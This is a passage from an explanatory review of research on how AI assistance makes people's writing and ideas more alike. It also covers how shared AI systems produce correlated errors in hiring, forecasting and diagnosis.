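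In advertising, too, the effect depended on the kind of help AI gave. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) cites an experiment by Chen and Chan in which the similarity of people's advertisements rose by 60% when AI wrote the text for them and by 32% when it reviewed what they had written.

### Giving people different suggestions

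Wan and Kalman argue that Doshi and Hauser's stories converged because every writer received ideas from the same request to GPT-4. When they sent GPT-4 one of those requests 30 times, the plots had an average similarity of 91.0 out of 100. They then had GPT-4o write 300 plots in the role of ten invented characters, including a technology enthusiast from the Caribbean who loves comedy. Plots from different characters had an average similarity of 82.9.

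Next, 97 people wrote stories, either alone or with the option of requesting plots drawn at random from the 300. Similarity to the group average was 90.6 without AI, 90.1 with one plot and 90.2 with up to five, and these differences were not significant. When Wan and Kalman compared every pair of stories instead, the one-plot group was significantly more varied than the unaided group, but a more cautious version of that analysis found no significant difference. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the AI plots reduced variety, and weak evidence that offering one plot increased it.

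It is less clear that the characters made the difference. No group received plots from a single repeated request, so the comparison is with Doshi and Hauser's published results. The effect of one AI idea differs by about 1.4 points between the two experiments, which is more than chance would usually produce, but the experiments may have differed in other ways. The sample was also small, and Wan and Kalman estimate that it gave them only a 55% chance of detecting differences of the size they observed.

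Giving a language model a detailed persona may not make its suggestions as varied as people's own ideas. Dong and Yakura had three language models imitate each of their participants, using details such as age, education and native language. Every simulated group's writing was less varied than every human group's, including that of the people who had seen AI metaphors. The most varied simulation, by Claude Sonnet 4.6, was about three-quarters as varied as the unaided writers' work.

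Using more than one assistant might also help. In an experiment from *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, 247 people each wrote a creative essay and an argumentative one, with five minutes for each. One group had no AI, another received short comments from either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and a third received comments from both, with each model in a different role, such as challenging the argument or checking its evidence. A language model then listed the main points of every essay, and the researchers measured how similar the points were across people.

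Average similarity was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant was significant but very small. The difference between one assistant and two was not quite significant (p = 0.065), so the experiment is only weak evidence that a second assistant protects variety. Essay quality improved by 0.33 points with one assistant and 0.23 with two, on a scale from 1 to 5.

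The second assistant may have worked by exposing people to more possibilities, as the researchers intended. But people with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused, and one said the pop-up comments were distracting, so they may instead have used the advice less. The one-assistant and two-assistant groups also differed in both the number of models and the models' roles, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of number and role.

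### What different requests do to student essays

People can also change what they ask for. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rewrite each of 1,375 existing student essays on car-free cities or the American electoral college in response to three different requests. GPT-5 then scored the originals and the rewrites for quality and for five structural features. Average quality rose from 2.69 to between 4.23 and 4.74 out of 6.

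The table shows how much the variance of each score, a measure of its spread across essays, changed after rewriting.

| Feature | "Please improve" | Strengthen the argument and add counterarguments | "Rewrite in your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical links within and between paragraphs | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
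| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract claims and examples | +36% | +41% | +31% |

The loss of variance in logical links is mostly good, because it reflects weak essays reaching a standard that teachers want all students to meet, which is to connect their paragraphs well. The third of essays with the weakest links rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07 out of 5, and the third with the strongest rose from 3.49 to 4.12. The convergence in structure is less welcome, because the most original essays became more conventional.

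Vague requests made the essays more alike in depth of argument, while the specific request made them deeper on average and more varied in depth. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that homogenisation depends on how people use AI and is not an intrinsic property of it. Their evidence supports this only for some features, because the variance in links and in structure fell with all three requests.

The scores also measure quality or degree rather than content. Two essays can argue for opposite conclusions in equal depth, or make the same argument at different depths. The increased variance in depth scores therefore does not show that the students' arguments became more different from one another.

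No students used AI in this study. The results show what would happen if everyone submitted GPT-5-mini's first rewrite unchanged. Students who reject some of the changes would probably keep more of their own structure, but Inoshita and colleagues note that a longer exchange could gradually draw them towards the AI's habits.

### Cultural style and opinion

AI can also make writers from one culture sound more like those from another. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha in which AI suggestions moved people's writing towards Western styles and weakened its cultural nuances. This is probably because the suggestions themselves favour Western styles. According to researchers at the University of Southern California, language models often give American or European examples even when users write in other languages, and describe other traditions in less detail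 or more stereotypically.

An average similarity score can't clearly show which group's writing changed. If Indian writers adopted American conventions while American writers changed nothing, the combined group would become more alike, but only the Indian writers would have lost conventions of their own. To detect this, a researcher has to measure how much each group's writing changed and in which direction.

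The evidence on opinions is more about persuasion than homogenisation. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with a model that favoured one view moved towards that view. Such a shift does not always reduce the variety of opinions. If everyone's support for a policy rises by one point on a ten-point scale, people still disagree as much as before. Opinions converge only if those furthest from the model's view move more than the others. Even then, people who used models with opposite views could move further apart.

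Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike* describes an opinion paper from March 2026 arguing that chatbots are standardising how people speak, write and think. The experiments on writing support a modest version of the claim about style, but they provide much less evidence about thought, because a person may accept an AI's wording or idea without changing how they reason.

### After the AI is gone

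*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) describes an experiment in which 61 college students did creative tasks over seven days, with a follow-up 30 days later. One group had ChatGPT for five days, and the other worked alone throughout. The ChatGPT users were more creative while they had it, but fell back to their original level without it on day seven and at the follow-up. Their work also became increasingly alike while they used ChatGPT and remained more alike after they stopped, which suggests that the similarity did not come only from copying its suggestions.

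This evidence is tentative because each group had only about 30 students. The students may have remembered particular ideas, or they may have learned a general way of answering and applied it to new tasks. A lasting habit of this kind would be more worrying. Dolan reports that the few studies in the meta-analysis that gave people new tasks after they had used AI also suggest that the similarity carries over. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary.

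If the effect lasts, the other experiments understate the total loss, because many people in their unaided groups probably use chatbots in daily life.

### Does the laboratory exaggerate the effect?

Most of these experiments give everyone the same task. Critics can object that this exaggerates homogenisation, because real users, like the job applicants with different careers, rarely make identical requests.

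The unaided participants have the same task, so sharing a task makes responses more alike within both groups and can't by itself create a difference between the groups. But it can make the difference larger by leading the AI to give everyone similar suggestions, which is how Wan and Kalman explain the loss of diversity in Doshi and Hauser's experiment.

How realistic the shared task is depends on whose outputs a researcher wants to compare. Among all the texts people write in a day, few pairs share a subject, so AI can have little effect on the average similarity. But an admissions officer reads hundreds of answers to the same question, and a company that asks its staff how to cut costs receives many proposals to solve the same problem. For these readers, the laboratory task is fairly realistic. The meta-analysis also found the strongest effect in tasks with a defined problem.

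More direct evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Some of the studies that de Rooij and Biskjaer pooled compared published essays or artworks from before and after generative AI became common, and these showed a small but significant loss of diversity. The size of the loss is uncertain because there were few such studies and other things may have changed over the same years. But the finding suggests that the laboratory set-up is not the only cause of homogenisation.

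Laboratory sessions are also short, and the students in *When ChatGPT is gone* had the assistant for only five days. Someone who uses the same assistant every day for years could absorb more of its habits, or learn to ask it for less predictable ideas.

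## Shared errors when many people use the same system

Similar cover letters can all be good. When a task has one right answer, similarity does harm only if people get the same case wrong. Advice from a shared system can make this more common even while it makes each person more accurate, because people who follow the advice also copy the system's mistakes.

Suppose three reviewers judge the same yes-or-no cases, and each errs in 20% of them. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.8% of cases (20% × 20% × 20%). If they all copy a system that is wrong 20% of the time, all three are wrong in 20% of cases.

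| How the reviewers decide | Each reviewer wrong | Majority wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 20% | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| Each follows the system in a random half of cases | 20% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| All copy a system that errs in 20% of cases | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| All copy a system that errs in 12% of cases | 12% | 12% | 12% |

In the bottom row, the system makes every reviewer more accurate, but their majority vote is wrong 12% of the time, compared with 10.4% when they work independently. A majority can correct one reviewer's mistake only if the other two do not share it.

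Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. An independent second reviewer would disagree with 80% of the first reviewer's mistakes, but if both copied the same system, the second would disagree with none of them. According to Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, adding one AI to a group of human diagnosticians substantially improved their diagnoses, because people and AI make different errors. The gain would be smaller if the people had already adopted the AI's answers.

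Now suppose the reviewers work for three employers, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. A qualified applicant who applies to all three receives 0.6 wrong rejections on average, whether or not the employers share a system. If their errors are independent, all three reject fewer than one in 100 qualified applicants, compared with one in five if a shared system leads them to wrongly reject the same people.

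The same can happen with estimates. If two people guess £800 and £1,200 for a rent that is actually £1,000, their average is exactly right. If both then adopt an AI's suggestion of £1,100, each is £100 out instead of £200, but their average is now £100 out too. According to *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023), the group improves only if individual errors shrink faster than the diversity of predictions.

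### Measures of shared error

The correlation of errors is 0 when two people's errors are unrelated and 1 when they always err together. In the table, it is 0 for independent reviewers, 0.25 for those who follow the system half the time, and 1 for those who copy it. If k people make estimates with equally large errors that correlate at ρ, their average is as good as the average of this many independent estimates:

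effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

When people's errors have a correlation of 0.25, three people count as two independent ones, and no number of people counts as more than four. Majority votes have a similar limit. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, show that shared errors can keep a committee's error rate from falling below a certain level, however many members it has.

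Even modest correlation between advisers' errors makes unanimous mistakes far more common. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. With independent errors, the whole panel would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation setting of 0.2, it was wrong about once in 2,000, and with 0.5, about once in 66. In these cases, the user would see no disagreement that might prompt them to doubt the answer.

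For multiple-choice questions, researchers also measure how often two judges choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. With four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. The measure is useless for yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers always match, and it does not show how often both judges are wrong.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, start from the person whom the decisions affect. They call it a systemic failure when every decision-maker fails the same person, and compare its frequency with what independence would produce:

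homogenisation = observed rate of failure by every decision-maker ÷ product of their separate failure rates

A ratio of 1 means that shared failures are no more common than chance would produce. In the table, the ratio is 5.5 for reviewers who follow the system half the time (4.4% ÷ 0.8%) and 25 for those who copy the system that errs in 20% of cases. It is 69 for those who copy the better system, although that system fails fewer people. Reports therefore need to give the observed rate alongside the ratio, because the ratio can be high even when the failure rate is low.

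### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. An obvious danger is that the algorithm may fail everywhere at once when conditions change. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that it can do harm even in normal conditions. Their argument has four premises:

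1. Two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.
2. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a shared algorithm. The evaluators are equally accurate and err independently. The algorithm is more accurate, but gives both firms the same ranking.
3. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better, on average, than the runner-up on that list. At equal accuracy, the firm that hires second therefore does better with a fresh ranking than with the first firm's.
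4. The firm that hires second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because better candidates are left.

Suppose a firm's rival uses the algorithm. If the algorithm were only as accurate as the firm's own evaluator, the firm would prefer the evaluator, by premise 3. If the algorithm were perfect, the firm would prefer the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the firm would do equally well with either. By premise 4, a firm using an evaluator does worse when its rival uses the algorithm than when its rival uses an evaluator. At that accuracy, both firms would therefore do better if neither used the algorithm than if both did.

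If the algorithm is slightly more accurate still, each firm gains by adopting it whatever the other does, but when both adopt it, they make worse hires on average than if both had kept their evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

The theorem shows only that this can happen. An algorithm that is much more accurate than the evaluators benefits both firms. In one of the paper's examples, the shared algorithm lowers the total value of the hires by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Losses can be much larger in other cases. Premise 3 fails under one standard model of ranking errors, where sharing an algorithm makes no difference.

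Raghavan later co-wrote a critical review of the case against monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). It cites a result that, when firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the best possible arrangement is at most twice as good as the one they reach on their own, and usually the difference is much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models.

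### When everyone fails the same person

Average quality can hide what happens to individuals. Bommasani and colleagues define outcome homogenisation as the extent to which the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. They report that about 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, relied on one supplier of hiring tools, HireVue.

Researchers tested whether systems that share components fail the same people more often. Using US census data, they trained separate models to predict whether someone was employed, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. The models either all learned from the same sample of people or each learned from a different one. Across this and other data sets, shared training data generally made failures more homogeneous, with some exceptions.

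The models' error rates were almost the same in both conditions, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the difference. Checking by racial group could also have missed it, because homogenisation was clearer for individuals than for groups.

Results were mixed for foundation models, general models that developers adapt to many tasks. In tests on photographs, models built on a shared foundation model had less homogeneous failures than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. In tests on text, the result depended on how the researchers adapted the model. Shared components therefore justify checking for shared failures but don't prove that they occur.

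Some cases are hard for everyone, which could explain part of the overlap. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found more systemic failures on images whose labels people disputed. But there were also images that every system got wrong even though nearly all the human labellers agreed about them, so difficulty for people does not explain all of the overlap.

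### The case for consistency

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture leaves more people without jobs. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will not get one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Once one firm hires its top candidate, the candidate it ranked second may become the next firm's first choice.

In the three-employer example, sharing a system left more people rejected by all three because each employer could accept any number of applicants. The reply is therefore strong when the number of jobs is fixed but weaker in medicine, where three doctors missing the same disease doesn't give another patient a correct diagnosis.

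In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. When 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. With unrelated random rankings, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates for the job.

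In the other simulation, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs. Those who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because a successful applicant tended to have several offers to choose from. Applying widely also helped less. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find work when rankings were random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used one model. The firms hired the best people when they used the newest models, which were accurate enough to make up for having more correlated errors than models picked at random.

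Consistency can also be fair in itself, because similar applicants get similar treatment. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when outcomes depend on one ranking instead of many.

They also point out that human errors are not independent. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with non-native accents. In Steyvers and colleagues' photograph experiment, two people's scores were about as closely correlated as two classifiers'. The top row of the reviewers table therefore makes unaided people look better than they are. A fair test would compare assisted people with real unaided people.

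A single system can also pool many judgements. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, firms hired the best candidates when they shared one ranking that averaged all their separate estimates. Separate rankings did almost as well, and a shared ranking based on one estimate per candidate did worst. Hedden and Raghavan accept that it may be impractical to collect so much information in one place.

The objection they find most compelling is that monoculture discourages exploration. If a good candidate makes a poor first impression on a shared platform, every recruiter may stop seeing that person. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options, always taking the one with the better record so far. The simulated people failed to identify the better option more often when they all shared one record than when separate groups kept their own. A shared algorithm could deliberately give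 more chances to candidates it is uncertain about, but each recruiter would rather see the candidates who look best today.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

People who use different assistants can still share errors, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set, compared with 13% expected by chance, and 60% on the second, compared with 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company.

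Chance is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would probably choose them more often too. This may also partly explain the result for accurate models, since the few questions they miss are more likely to have an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

Asking several models gives limited protection against shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Shared errors may not explain all of the gap between the vote and the best model, because weaker models may have outvoted stronger ones.

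*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among people. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1, so any two cautious forecasters will seem to make similar errors. Two people who answered "50%" every time would have a correlation of 1. Without the same calculation for people on the same questions, the gap between 0.77 and 0.1–0.3 is weak evidence that models are more alike than people.

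*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) is a larger survey that does include a human comparison, but it does not concern errors. It covered 44 models when it began in July 2026 and 105 by October. Each model gave one-word answers to 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. When asked simply to pick a word, models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

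For 20 of the categories, Parikh had data on the first answers that people gave. On average, the most common answer accounted for 69% of answers among models and 36% among people. The two procedures differed, since the human data came from American undergraduates who listed as many examples as they could in about 2004, but the gap is still large. Assistants from major companies were among the most conformist models.

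Parikh concludes that consulting three assistants amounts to drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution. The evidence supports this well for choices between equally valid answers. But because an answer such as "oak" is not a mistake, the census cannot show how often the assistants would be wrong on the same question.

### Shared errors among assisted people

When models make the same errors, people come to share those errors only if they adopt the models' answers. Few experiments have measured how strongly the errors of assisted people correlate. In a small study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists who saw the software's marks from the start agreed more with one another and followed the software more closely when it was wrong.

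*Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a direct test. In the experiments, AI advice made individuals more accurate, but their answers converged and they lost some knowledge that the AI did not have. When the researchers simulated groups from these data, groups with AI were far less effective than groups without it. This loss depends on how the researchers combined the answers in the simulation. They also found that personalised advice worked well for both individuals and groups.

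*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) describes a randomised experiment in which 991 people forecast six quantities, such as the number of flights on a given day. One group used GPT-4 Turbo prompted to forecast carefully, another used GPT-4 Turbo prompted to reason in biased ways, and a control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts. The table shows errors on a common scale for individuals and for each group's median forecast, with and without a question about Bitcoin's computing power that many participants seem to have misunderstood.

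| Assistant | Individuals, all questions | Median forecast, all questions | Individuals, without Bitcoin | Median forecast, without Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, careful | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, biased | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Over all six questions, neither version of GPT-4 Turbo made the median forecast worse. Without the Bitcoin question, the biased assistant still reduced individual error by 30%, but it nearly doubled the error of the median. This is consistent with unaided errors mostly cancelling out and the assistant pushing everyone in the same direction. The evidence is tentative, because the researchers dropped the question after seeing the results and only five remained. The careful assistant helped individuals without harming the median, so shared advice does not always make a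 group's forecast worse.

Misleading advice can also overturn a correct majority. In *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), people judged ten health-related statements before and after AI feedback, which was deliberately wrong for five of them. When the wrong feedback came with a plausible explanation, the majority changed to the wrong answer on all three statements it had first judged correctly. When the feedback was only "true" or "false", no majority changed. Three statements are too few to show how often this would happen elsewhere.

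Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker still. Spiro looked for signs of AI influence in forecasts on 179 questions that were open on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than one would expect from their movement towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It also used the first forecasts recorded after 1 February 2023, when most forecasters had had little time to adopt chatbots.

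Spiro calls for an experiment that randomly assigns forecasters to work with or without AI. Adding a third group whose members use different assistants would show whether variety among the systems reduces shared errors. Researchers could also use existing data from experiments that gave many people the same questions with and without advice to measure how often participants were wrong on the same questions. Most studies report only how often each person was wrong.
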